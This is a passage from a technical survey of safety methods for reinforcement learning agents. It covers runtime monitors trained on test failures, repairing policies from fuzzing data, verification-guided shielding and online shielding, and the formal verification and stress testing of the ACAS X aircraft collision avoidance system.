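If $C$ is 1 per cent, the limit rises from 0.05 to about 1.05 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from the shared fault, so further improving the policy or the shield alone would hardly reduce it. For nuclear systems, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that one in 100,000 could be a reasonable value for $C$.

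These formulas cover only harm that a safeguard fails to prevent. A safeguard can also cause harm by intervening when it should not, as the monitor on Flight 903 did. A shield would do this by replacing a safe action with a dangerous one. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that if false alarms have serious consequences, the probability that a monitor can raise one may have to be as low as one in a million. A probability of about one in a thousand may be acceptable if the monitor passes enough realistic tests to show that, even if it can raise false alarms, it would do so at a rate of only about one in a thousand.

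## Turning test failures into runtime monitors and repaired policies

Developers can use recordings of failed tests to find mistakes in a shield's model, to train a runtime monitor, or to retrain the policy so that it stops failing in the same way.

### How SMARLA predicts a violation

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor whose only input is the agent's Q-values, the returns the agent expects from each available action. The monitor therefore needs neither an environment model nor the weights of the agent's network, but it works only for agents that learn Q-values and choose from a fixed list of actions.

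To build the monitor, the researchers ran a trained agent from random starting states and labelled each episode safe or unsafe. As in STARLA, they encoded each episode as a row of zeros and ones showing which groups of similar states it had visited, then trained a random forest to predict violations from these rows. In Cart-Pole, 424,962 recorded states fell into 1,659 groups.

During operation, the row fills up as the agent moves from group to group. After every step $t$, each of the forest's $m$ trees estimates the probability that the episode will end in a violation. SMARLA takes the average $\bar{p}_t$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of these estimates and calculates the interval

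$$\bar{p}_t \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt{m}}$$

In the main experiments, it raised an alarm as soon as the upper end of the interval reached 50 per cent. Waiting for the lower end to reach 50 per cent gave fewer false alarms, but in Cart-Pole the average alarm came 16 steps later.

The interval measures only how much the trees disagree. They all learned from the same episodes, so they can agree and still be wrong. Adding trees would narrow the interval without adding evidence. The interval is a practical way to adjust how early the alarm sounds, but it does not give the range in which the true risk lies.

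The researchers tested the monitor on 1,000 new random episodes for each of three tasks. The last column gives the average number of steps between the alarm and the violation.

| Task | Violation | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average step of the alarm | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | cart leaves the track | 99 of 99 | 11 | 41 | 104 |
| Mountain Car | car crosses the left border | 132 of 132 | 2 | 21 | 74 |
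| Highway driving | collision | 40 of 59 | 46 | 4 | 3 |

In the two simple tasks, the monitor caught every violation long before it happened. On the highway, it missed about a third of the collisions, more than half of its alarms were false, and some alarms came only one step before the crash. The researchers suspected that the zeros and ones carried too little information for this task. When they recorded how often the agent had visited each group, the predictions became more accurate late in the episode, but false alarms rose to 67.

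### What SMARLA cannot recognise

Q-values reflect what the agent expects, so the monitor misses some of the hazards that the agent misses. If the ledge robot's sensors do not register water, its Q-values are the same on the wet ledge as on the dry one, so SMARLA's estimate is also the same.

A changed environment can also produce states whose Q-values fit none of the known groups. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest either stopping the agent or ignoring the unknown state. They ignored such states in their experiments, which did little harm because the states were rare. After deployment, many unknown states in a row could be the clearest sign that something has changed, so stopping is the safer choice wherever the agent can stop safely.

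Zolfagharian pairs SMARLA with STARLA, but the SMARLA monitor learned from random runs rather than from failures that STARLA found. Random runs were enough because the agents failed often. In Cart-Pole, 215 of the 2,200 training episodes were unsafe. An agent that failed once in 10,000 episodes would need more than two million random episodes to produce as many failures. Search is therefore a more practical source of training data for reliable agents, provided that the failures it finds resemble those in operation.

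### Monitors trained on fuzzers' crashes

Kang and colleagues trained monitors for the two-legged robot BipedalWalker on crashes found by the six test methods they had compared. They cut a 25-step window from each recorded run, taken immediately before the fall if the robot fell and from a random point if it did not.

Each data set contained 3,000 windows, 30 per cent of them from crashes. A neural network designed for time series learned to distinguish the crash windows from the others using the robot's observations and actions. The researchers trained one monitor for each test method and evaluated it on crashes from all six methods.

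Every monitor was at least 93 per cent accurate on every method's crashes. The false-positive rate, the share of safe windows that set off an alarm, was mostly below 1 per cent and never above 5.16 per cent. Kang and colleagues conclude that crashes found by different methods share features that a monitor can learn.

The accuracy figures overstate how well the monitors work. Crashes made up 30 per cent of the data, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 70 per cent accurate. The monitor trained on crashes from random testing was 93.2 per cent accurate on CureFuzz's crashes, with a false-positive rate of 0.24 per cent, so nearly all of its errors must have been missed crashes. If crashes also made up 30 per cent of the evaluation data, the monitor missed about 22 per cent of them.

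A monitor's accuracy depended on which crashes it was trained on. The monitor trained on the generative method's crashes was at least 96.8 per cent accurate on all six sets. A developer who trains a monitor on one method's failures should at least check it against failures from another.

### From accuracy to useful alarms

Crashes are much rarer in operation than in these data sets, which makes false alarms a larger share of all alarms. The BipedalWalker agent failed in 1.6 per cent of random tests. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of crashes and has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The share of its alarms that are right is

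$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.016}{0.95 \times 0.016 + 0.01 \times 0.984} \approx 0.61$$

In 10,000 episodes of operation, the monitor would correctly predict 152 of 160 crashes and raise about 98 false alarms, so about 61 per cent of its alarms would be right. If 30 per cent of episodes ended in a crash, as in the experiment, about 98 per cent would be right. At the highest false-positive rate in the experiment, 5.16 per cent, only 23 per cent of alarms in operation would be right.

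This calculation assumes that the monitor makes one decision per episode, but in operation it decides repeatedly. A BipedalWalker test lasts up to 300 steps, or 12 separate windows. If each safe window had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, about 11 per cent of safe episodes would have one, and only about 12 per cent of the episodes with an alarm would end in a crash. False alarms probably cluster in certain episodes, so the real figures could be quite different, but the experiment gives no way to calculate them.

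The experiment also provides little evidence of how early a monitor could warn. Every crash window ended at the crash, so the monitor's input included the robot losing its balance. Recognising a fall that has already begun is much easier than predicting one. The SMARLA experiments are more informative here because the forest made its predictions using only the steps so far.

### An alarm needs a fallback action

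Neither group measured whether alarms prevent accidents. Zolfagharian and colleagues let every episode continue after an alarm to see whether the prediction came true. To turn the monitor into an enforcer, a developer has to add a fallback, such as emergency braking, a simpler controller, or a human operator.

A fallback triggered by a learned monitor may come too late. The monitor's alarm means only that the run resembles earlier runs that ended badly, so a safe continuation may no longer exist. For example, a walking robot that is already toppling may fall whatever it does next. A shield computed from a safety game, by contrast, permits an action only if a safe continuation exists.

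False alarms also matter more once they trigger an action. If 61 per cent of alarms are right, about two interventions in five interrupt a run that would have ended safely. The ledge robot's fallback could be to move carefully, so a false alarm would delay it by a few seconds. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason could cause the collision that the monitor was meant to prevent. The acceptable rate of false alarms therefore depends on the fallback, so a developer needs to know the fallback to choose a sensible alarm threshold.

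### Retraining on crashes

A monitor leaves the faulty policy unchanged. Kang and colleagues also tried to repair the BipedalWalker policy by training it further on the crashes.

The agent's learning algorithm uses a replay buffer, a store of past steps that it repeatedly samples. The researchers filled the buffer with 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from the agent's original training. They made each crash step ten times as likely to be drawn as each of the others, so slightly more than half of the samples came from crashes. After 50,000 small updates, they ran the same test method on the repaired agent for 12 hours and compared the number of crashes with the number before the repair.

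By this measure, quality-diversity search produced the best training data. It found 2,418 crashes before the repair and 1,414 afterwards, a drop of 41.5 per cent. Repairing the policy with MDPFuzz's crashes reduced MDPFuzz's count by 19.5 per cent, while repairing it with CureFuzz's crashes left CureFuzz's count unchanged.

The researchers then tested each repaired agent with the other five methods and on the 1,000 random situations they had used to estimate the original agent's failure rate. The original agent had failed in 16 of those situations. Some of the repaired agents' failures were regression faults, meaning that the original agent had passed the same test.

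| Crashes used for the repair | Change in crashes found by the same method | Change in crashes found by random testing | Change in crashes found by MDPFuzz | Failures in 1,000 random situations | Regression faults among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% | 19 | 15 |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | −19.5% | 13 | 9 |
| Generative method | −14.1% | +27.6% | +15.3% | 13 | 11 |
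| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −6.7% | 16 | 14 |
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | −24.5% | 26 | 20 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | +26.1% | 17 | 13 |

The agent repaired with quality-diversity data looked much safer when retested with quality-diversity search, but MDPFuzz found 30.7 per cent more crashes in it than in the original agent. The worst result came from repair with CureFuzz's crashes, after which random testing found 47.8 per cent more crashes than in the original. Kang and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting, in which the agent adapts to one method's unusual crashes and behaves worse elsewhere.

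They attribute the 41.5 per cent drop to the variety of the crashes that quality-diversity search supplies, but their other results make this doubtful. When they tested the other five repaired agents with quality-diversity search, four showed a larger drop. The largest, 79.5 per cent, was for the agent repaired with SeqDivFuzz's crashes. The drop may therefore depend more on how quality-diversity search responds to any change in the policy than on the quality of its crashes as training data.

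Only the crashes found by SeqDivFuzz made the agent more robust against all six methods, reducing the number of crashes each method found by between 2.0 and 79.5 per cent. SeqDivFuzz had found 85 crashes before the repair, far fewer than any other method, so a large collection of failures is evidently not necessary. The researchers suggest that it did well because it discards runs that resemble earlier ones. That is plausible, but they report the crash counts without a measure of variation, and the result comes from one task.

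### New faults in place of old ones

The original agent failed 16 of the tests on the 1,000 random situations. After repair with quality-diversity data, it passed 12 of those 16 but failed 15 tests that it had passed before, for a total of 19 failures. Across all the data sets, each repair fixed between 10 and 14 of the old failures and introduced between 9 and 20 new ones.

Two of the repaired agents had slightly fewer total failures than the original, one had the same number and three had more. A developer who reran only the 16 failed tests would still see a large improvement in every case.

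Differences of a few failures in 1,000 tests may be due to chance. The longer runs are more reliable, because random testing can run hundreds of thousands of tests of this robot in 12 hours. The agent repaired with the generative method's crashes failed 13 of the 1,000 tests, three fewer than before, but 12 hours of random testing found 27.6 per cent more crashes.

Regression faults are hard to avoid because all of the policy's decisions depend on the same network weights. An update that changes what the robot does just before one kind of fall can also change how it walks on easy ground. Mixing ordinary steps into the training data should limit this, but here it did not prevent it. Crash recordings are also limited as training data because they show what went wrong but not what the agent should have done.

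### Repair with examples of safe behaviour

Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, had already tried a method that supplies this missing information. It builds on the boundary states of *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* and works as follows:

1. A genetic algorithm mutates the reference trace into many different action sequences that complete the task.
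2. The agent takes its safety tests, which start at the boundary states. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that a random action replaces the agent's choice, so the tests also show how well it copes with small disturbances.
3. For every place where the agent fails, the method collects steps from successful sequences that passed nearby.
4. The agent trains on a mixture of these steps and its own experience. The share of successful examples rises gradually from zero to a half, so that the policy does not change abruptly.
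5. After 5,000 more episodes of ordinary practice, the agent takes the tests again. If it still fails any, the repair starts over with both the old and the new failures.

The researchers repaired agents that had played *Super Mario Bros.* for 15,000 episodes. For comparison, they trained the same agents without repair for another 15,000 episodes, the total used by the search for examples and two rounds of repair.

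On the game's third level, the extra training did not make the agent safer. The first round of repair reduced test failures almost to zero, but the agent earned little reward because it now failed at a point in the level that no test covered. The researchers added successful examples from that point. After the second round, the agent earned more reward and still failed few tests.

On the fourth level, the first round made the agent less safe overall. It corrected most of the original failures, but the agent began to fail other tests. The second round removed most of these failures, but one test still failed in three of the five repeated experiments. Extra training without repair could also make the agent less safe on this level, even though the reward function penalised dying.

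In a grid world with several rooms and lava, one round of repair reduced the share of failed tests to about 0.6 per cent on average. Extended training did not reduce it.

These results are good evidence that targeted repair can work better than longer training, and that one round may not be enough. They are weaker evidence about how safe the repaired agents were, because the final scores came from the same tests that had guided the repair. On the third level, for example, an agent with an almost perfect test score was failing a little further on. Tappler and colleagues did not retest their agents with an independent method, although Kang and colleagues later did so with theirs.

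### Choosing tests for a repaired policy

Tests chosen because the old policy failed them may be poorly suited to evaluating the repaired one. In experiments by Betten and colleagues, MDPFuzz searched for tests that one policy failed. Twenty other policies of similar strength failed about 88 per cent of these tests in the game Space Invaders but only about 24 per cent in Breakout. A repaired Breakout policy might therefore pass most of the old tests simply because it differs from the old policy, even if it is no better.

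Betten and colleagues propose reusable test suites, which consist of tests that many policies find hard. A group of $m$ policies attempts each candidate test $x$, and the test receives the score

$$\mathrm{difficulty}(x) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} O(x,\pi_j) & \text{if at least one policy passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $O(x,\pi_j)$ is 1 if policy $\pi_j$ fails and 0 if it passes. The second line excludes tests that may be impossible. To keep the suite varied, the method sorts the tests into cells according to how differently the policies behave and how confident they are in their choices. It keeps only the hardest test in each cell.

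Selecting from the tests MDPFuzz had generated with 15 policies instead of one raised the failure rates of the 20 unseen policies by roughly 5 to 17 percentage points in all four games. Adding more policies to the group made the suites harder still, but with diminishing returns, while the computation needed to run each candidate test grew in proportion to the number of policies.

The cells mattered most in Space Invaders. When the researchers took the 2,500 hardest tests without using the cells, the suite was so repetitive that the policies encountered only about two distinct observations per test, compared with about 31 with the cells.

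The study did not try the suites on repaired policies, and it counted a test as failed only if the game ended within ten steps, so slower failures would go unnoticed. The scoring also gives a difficulty of 0 to any test that every policy in the group passes, so the suite leaves that test out. Yet a regression fault can appear in such a test, because retraining may damage behaviour that used to be reliable. A developer rechecking a repaired policy therefore also needs ordinary random tests, including ones that the old policy passed.

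A test suite is no longer an independent check on a policy once the developer has used its failures to retrain that policy. To check the repaired policy independently, the developer can hold back part of the suite from the start or generate new tests with a method that was not used in the repair.

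## Using verification to decide where a shield must run

A shield that checks every decision still works after a policy has changed, but the checks take time. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tried to save much of that time by proving where a policy is already safe and switching the shield off there.

They trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks. In the simpler task, Particle World, an agent crosses a small arena and senses the distance to the nearest obstacle in four directions. The five best policies reached their target in 91 to 97 per cent of episodes, and none collided in 100 random trials. But for each of the five, a neural-network verifier found inputs that would make it move into an obstacle.

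This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a policy that passes a hundred trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of almost 3 per cent. In a separate measurement without a shield, the same policies had collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 per cent. If these are shares of episodes, the chance that all five policies would complete their trials without a collision was about 16 per cent. Some of the unsafe inputs may also never occur in operation, because the verifier considers every combination of sensor readings and positions, including some that no real map would produce.

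### How a verifier checks a neural network

A verifier takes a network $\mathcal{N}$, a condition $P$ on its inputs and a description $Q$ of unsafe outputs, and determines whether

$$\exists x : \; P(x) \wedge Q(\mathcal{N}(x))$$

If such an input exists, the verifier returns it as a counterexample. Otherwise, it has proved that the network behaves safely on every input that satisfies $P$.

In Particle World, the network outputs one number for each direction. The agent moves in the direction with the largest number, and the distance it moves is 0.055 times that number. If "up" has the largest output, 0.8, the agent moves up 0.044 units, which is unsafe if an obstacle above it is closer than that.

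The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The Particle World policies had only eight inputs and two hidden layers of 16 neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifiers also work on much larger networks. One of the competition's benchmarks uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it covers only changes to the pixels of particular images. Verification-guided shielding requires checking the policy's whole input range. Another of the competition's benchmarks does cover entire state spaces, but its nine control tasks have only two to six state variables each.

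Verifiers also make mistakes. The winning tool had one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the tool in fourth place had 94. A false proof of safety would be dangerous because the shield would be off in a region where the policy needs it. A long-term goal of the competition is to require tools to produce proofs for their safety verdicts.

### Mapping the safe regions

The method has five steps:

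1. **Split the input space.** An algorithm called ε-ProVe, from *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), tries random inputs from a region. If it finds no violation, it labels the region safe. Otherwise, it either splits the region and repeats the process or labels the whole region unsafe.
2. **Prove the safe regions.** A verifier called Marabou checks each region that ε-ProVe labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region becomes unsafe.
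3. **Cluster the unsafe regions.** Particle World policies had about 60,000 of these on average, and searching such a long list at every step could use up the time saved. A clustering algorithm merges them into fewer, larger regions.
4. **Simplify the description.** A solver can turn the list into a shorter logical formula. In the experiments, this was slightly slower than using the regions directly, so Corsi and colleagues left it out of the evaluation.
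5. **Run the policy.** At each step, a program looks up the current input. In an unsafe region, the shield checks the policy's action and replaces it if necessary. Elsewhere, the agent carries out the action without a check.

Step 2 is needed because random sampling can miss rare unsafe inputs. A sample of 3,500 inputs from a region will almost certainly include an unsafe one if 0.5 per cent of the region's inputs are unsafe, but will almost certainly include none if only one in a million is.

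Clustering unsafe regions can make the shield run on some safe inputs, but the shield still covers every unsafe input. For example, if a network with a single input is unsafe from 0.20 to 0.25 and from 0.30 to 0.32, merging the two regions gives one from 0.20 to 0.32. The shield then also runs on the safe inputs between 0.25 and 0.30.

The proof has to cover the same requirement the shield enforces. In Particle World, the agent has no momentum, so proving that its next move will not hit anything is enough. A car needs room to brake, so a verifier that checked only for immediate crashes might leave the shield off until no safe action was left.

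In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a mathematical model provides a set of safe states and a runtime monitor whose condition keeps the car within that set. A verifier then checks whether the neural network's action meets this condition in every state of the set. If it does, and the model is right, the monitor never has to intervene.

The Particle World proofs may also miss some unsafe choices. Corsi and colleagues typically counted a violation only if the unsafe action outscored the alternatives by a certain margin, so a region labelled safe could still contain unsafe choices with a smaller margin.

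### How much time the map saved

In the second task, Mapless Navigation, a robot with a laser scanner can drive and turn at the same time. The table gives the range across five policies for each task. A slowdown of 40 means an episode took 40 times as much computing time as with the policy alone.

| Task | Slowdown with full shield | Slowdown with guided shield | Decisions with guided shield active | Time saved |
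|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 | 13–22 | 29–45% | 41–65% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 | 1.5–3.6 | 1–62% | 21–71% |

For each Particle World policy, the proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a cluster with 160 processors. Splitting took four to eight minutes, and clustering took up to about four minutes. Building the shield itself took less than three seconds.

The map could still be much tighter. The full shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the Particle World policies' actions, while the guided shield was active for 29 to 45 per cent of decisions. Most of the guided shield's checks were therefore on actions that were already safe.

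Looking up the input also takes time. One Mapless Navigation policy used the shield for only 1.3 per cent of its decisions, which alone would have caused a slowdown of about 1.05. The measured slowdown was 1.6, and the lookup probably accounts for most of the difference.

The guarantee for the Mapless Navigation results is weaker because Corsi and colleagues saved time by using ε-ProVe instead of full proofs. ε-ProVe ensures, with a chosen confidence, that at most a small share of the inputs it labels safe are unsafe. Even full proofs would not have ruled out every collision, since the laser beams were 30 degrees apart and an obstacle could stand between two of them.

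The method has the usual requirements of a model and a formal specification. According to the paper, the shield may also choose a safe action that is bad for the task, and Marabou supports only some types of network.

### When a shield is expensive

The slowdown of 31 to 40 times is partly due to the set-up. The policies were so small that they ran very quickly, and each shield contained 1,000 logical formulas.

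With a larger policy, a shield may add almost nothing to the computing time. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a safety filter on a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and instructions into movements. The filter's main calculation took about 2 milliseconds per step, while a single call to the policy took at least 177 milliseconds.

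The computing time a shield adds also depends on its type. In an aircraft-taxiing task, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) measured average times from 9.4 microseconds to 83 milliseconds per check, depending on how the shield handled uncertain perception. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* moved most of the analysis offline, and its shield never added more than 15 per cent to training time.

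Some applications can tolerate a slow shield. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield for diabetes treatment that predicted the effects of each action increased the running time of an evaluation from 2–11 seconds to 84–434 seconds. The paper notes that this may matter less in a clinic, where decisions are infrequent. A map of safe regions is most useful when a small policy makes frequent decisions and each shield check is slow.

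### Why tests cannot replace the proof

A developer could try to map the safe and unsafe regions with search-based tests instead of a verifier. Tests can identify unsafe regions because one failure is enough to mark a region as unsafe. VeRAPAk, the verifier described in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026), searches for failures first so that it has fewer regions left to prove safe.

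Tests cannot show which regions are safe. A shield that runs all the time can block an unsafe choice that the tests missed. If engineers switch the shield off wherever the tests found no failures, a missed failure can cause an accident. For the five Particle World policies, 100 trials without a failure would have seemed to justify switching the shield off everywhere, and the collisions would have returned.

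A verifier can make the opposite error and fail to prove that a safe policy is safe. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car that had no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs. Their verifier could not certify it and reported a possible violation after three steps. This may have been a rare event that the runs missed, or a false alarm caused by the verifier overestimating which states the car can reach. With a guided shield, a false alarm only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

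### Why retraining makes the map useless

The proofs apply to one set of network weights. Suppose the ledge robot moves carefully on the dry ledge, so the map marks the ledge as safe and the shield is off there. If retraining makes the robot move fast on the ledge, the shield stays off under the old map, and the risk of a fall rises from 0.01 to 0.1. A shield that was always on would have blocked the fast movement.

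Retraining can change a policy's decisions anywhere, as the new faults in Kang and colleagues' repaired agents showed, so the developer has to rebuild the whole map after each update. This makes the method impractical for an agent that keeps learning during operation.

Kresse and colleagues avoid retraining by changing small parts of a policy. Their method works on controllers that divide the input space into cells and choose one action for each cell. It calculates which states the system could reach and looks for a possible violation. If it finds one, it works backwards to a step where another action would have kept the system safe, changes the action in the cells involved, and checks the system again.

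In a car-following task, the method repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never hit the car ahead from any of the starting states covered. When the researchers supplied the set of states from which a collision was unavoidable, the repair changed about 8 per cent of the controller's behaviour, by the paper's measure, while retraining changed about 97 per cent. The repaired controllers no longer need a shield, but the proof depends on a model of the car's motion. The experiments covered only systems with few state variables.

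A one-time repair can also be faster overall. In one benchmark from *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), 200 runs took 95.7 seconds with repair, including the time spent on the repairs, and 573.2 seconds with a shield. The shield had to repeat its work each time the system met the same obstacle.

### Verifying a small part of a large policy

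Nobody can yet verify a whole vision-language-action model for every input. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore splits the policy in two. A large network processes images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which also receives readings from safety sensors and chooses the action.

ε-ProVe checks only the small network. It looks for regions where the action is safe for every list of numbers the large network could send, so a mistake by the large network cannot make the action unsafe there. As in the original method, the shield is needed only outside these regions.

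| Task | Input space certified | Episodes with a violation, no shield | Actions replaced by shield | Success without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0% | 0.09% | 100% and 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.12% | 73.1% and 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% | 80.1% and 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0.74% | 89.6% and 87.2% |

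With the shield, no violations occurred in any of the tasks. The paper describes the performance losses as small, but the vision-language-action model's success rate fell by 12 percentage points. That model also had more of its actions replaced than the custom model did, even though ε-ProVe had certified more of its input space. The certified share is a fraction of the input space's volume, so it does not show how often the robot enters the uncertified part.

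The same problem weakens the safety guarantee, which is again only probabilistic. The settings allowed up to 0.5 per cent of the certified inputs to be unsafe. Violations would therefore occur in at most 0.5 per cent of steps if the robot encountered all inputs equally often, but the paper's formula would give a limit of up to 50 per cent if the robot spent all its time in one hundredth of the input space.

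The researchers also tried a version of the indoor policy on a real robot for 18 episodes. It reached its goal in 61 per cent of them with or without the shield, but it collided in 28 per cent without the shield and in none with it. With only 18 episodes, the true collision rate with the shield could plausibly still be as high as 15 per cent. The method also covers only dangers that the safety sensors can measure, so it could not, for example, stop a robot from placing a glass too close to the edge of a table.

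### Online shielding

The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) runs its analysis while the agent is busy. It analyses only the states that the agent could soon reach, instead of analysing every state in advance.

A robot driving along a corridor, for example, has no decision to make until the next crossing. When the robot enters the corridor, the shield builds a small MDP of what could happen, including the movements of other agents, by the time the robot arrives and for a fixed number of steps afterwards. By the time the robot reaches the crossing, the shield should have computed the risk of each exit and can block any that are too dangerous. If another agent chooses its route in the meantime, the shield can update the risks.

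The researchers tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, even in the slowest of 200 calculations. Looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds, and looking close to 30 steps ahead took more than ten seconds on average. Jansen and colleagues' offline shield took about six hours to compute for a horizon of ten steps on a map of similar size, though in a different game.

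Online shielding does not depend on the policy's weights, so retraining does not affect it. However, the calculation has no guaranteed maximum duration, so the agent must be able to wait. The method would not suit the Particle World agent, which makes a new decision at every step. Könighofer and colleagues' shield also generally uses a relative risk threshold, and Heck and colleagues point out that such shields guarantee no limit on total risk.

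The same approach can shorten other calculations. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* recommends it for shields that would otherwise need an entry for every possible set of states, because most of them may never occur. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) applies it to verification. The paper's monitor checks a neural network's safety certificate only for the region the system is about to enter, and activates a fail-safe before the system leaves the certified region.

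The Snake experiments also suggest how to train a policy for verification-guided shielding. In one set of 1,000 games without a shield, an agent trained without one won 870, while an agent trained with one won 698. With a shield, both won just over 900. Penalising the shield-trained agent during training for each blocked action raised its wins without a shield only to 776. A verifier would probably find more unsafe regions in the shield-trained agent's policy, so the guided shield would have to run more often. Where accidents during training are harmless, as in a simulator, training without the shield may therefore produce a policy that needs it less.

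## Testing a shielded agent and ordering the steps of a pipeline

As the Snake experiments showed, an agent can do much worse without its shield than with it. A test can target the policy alone, the shield, or the shielded agent, and its result may not hold for the other two.

### Policy, shield and shielded agent

Two shielded agents with the same policy and shield can still behave differently if they replace blocked actions in different ways. The program by Brorholt and colleagues picks the permitted action with the highest Q-value, while another program might always brake.

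Tests of the bare policy may not apply to the shielded agent because the shield changes where the agent goes. Suppose a ledge robot prefers the shortcut, and a shield with a threshold of 0.001 blocks that route on the dry floor. The robot is on the ledge in every episode without the shield, but in only one out of a hundred with it. It spends the rest of its time in the corridor, where it has little experience. If it gets stuck there, ordinary runs of the bare policy will not reveal the problem.

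Tests of the shielded agent can miss faults in the policy. A robot whose policy moves fast on the ledge appears safe as long as a shield replaces that action. If the shield fails or someone switches it off, the robot moves fast. With a post-shield, the tester can find this fault by recording both the action the policy proposes and the one the robot carries out. With a pre-shield, the policy never proposes a blocked action, so the tester has to check which action it would choose without the restriction.

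Testing a shield requires agents that propose unsafe actions. A robot that already moves carefully and takes the corridor falls with probability 0.0001 both under a correct shield and under a broken one that blocks nothing. Heck and colleagues therefore had a good set of agents, pairing each shield with a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one that had learned to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random.

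### A collision avoidance system computed from a model

Aircraft collision avoidance is a well-documented case of engineers testing a runtime safety component in its own right. Many countries require large transport aircraft to carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed a successor, ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. Both systems are designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

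The developers of ACAS X computed its logic from an MDP that gives the probabilities of each aircraft climbing, descending or turning. The model assigns a very large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each alert. An algorithm calculated the expected penalty for every instruction in a large grid of situations and stored the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the nearest entries, interpolates between them and picks the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

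ACAS X resembles a shielded agent in the ways that matter for testing. The pilot takes the place of the policy, and a component computed from a model intervenes when there is danger. ACAS X is not a shield in the strict sense, because it weighs safety against unnecessary alerts and relies on the pilot to carry out its instructions.

### Checking the table against a proof

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) first determines when each instruction is safe. For "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", it calculates the lowest path an aircraft could take if its pilot complied, then draws the 500-by-100-foot danger zone around every point on that path. If the other aircraft is beside or below all of these zones, a pilot who follows the instruction cannot have a near collision. A theorem prover confirmed this for every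 position and speed the model allows.

A program then compared these safe regions with the table's instructions in all 648 billion situations on the grid. If pilots took three seconds to react, the instruction was outside its safe region in 2.3 per cent of situations, about 15 billion, although another instruction would have been safe. The other 97.7 per cent include situations where no instruction would have been safe. The percentages also do not measure how often pilots would get bad advice, because many situations on the grid seldom occur in flight.

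Some of the 15 billion were real faults. In one case, two aircraft would have passed safely if the first had kept climbing, but the table's instruction was to stop climbing. Following it led to a near collision about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced the fault largely to how the table estimated horizontal timing, and the developers began to improve it.

Many other counterexamples turned out to be harmless. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, report that when they ran such situations on the full system, it often resolved the conflict by changing its instruction later. Their original condition had required each instruction to be safe even if the pilot followed it for ever, so they proved a second condition, under which an instruction is acceptable if a later one can still correct it. This left between 32 and 899 million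 counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about pilots' reaction times and how sharply they manoeuvre.

The component on its own thus looked much worse than the system it belonged to. It could also have looked better than the system, because the proofs cover only part of what happens in flight. They assume that there is only one other aircraft, that it flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that ACAS X has exact values for all positions and speeds. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) criticise earlier analyses for restricting the other aircraft's manoeuvres so severely.

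### Searching for the most likely failure

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) ran the actual ACAS X software in a simulator and searched for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near collision. They searched for likely failures because almost any safety system fails if the other aircraft behaves strangely enough.

Their method trains a second reinforcement learning agent as an opponent. At each step, the opponent chooses a disturbance $x$, in this case how the pilots fly when they are not following an instruction. Its reward in state $s$ is

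$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a near collision} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed reward, $d$ is the smallest distance between the aircraft during the run, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability density of the disturbance. The distance guides the opponent towards a failure. Adding up the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the sequences that end in failure, the opponent prefers the likeliest.

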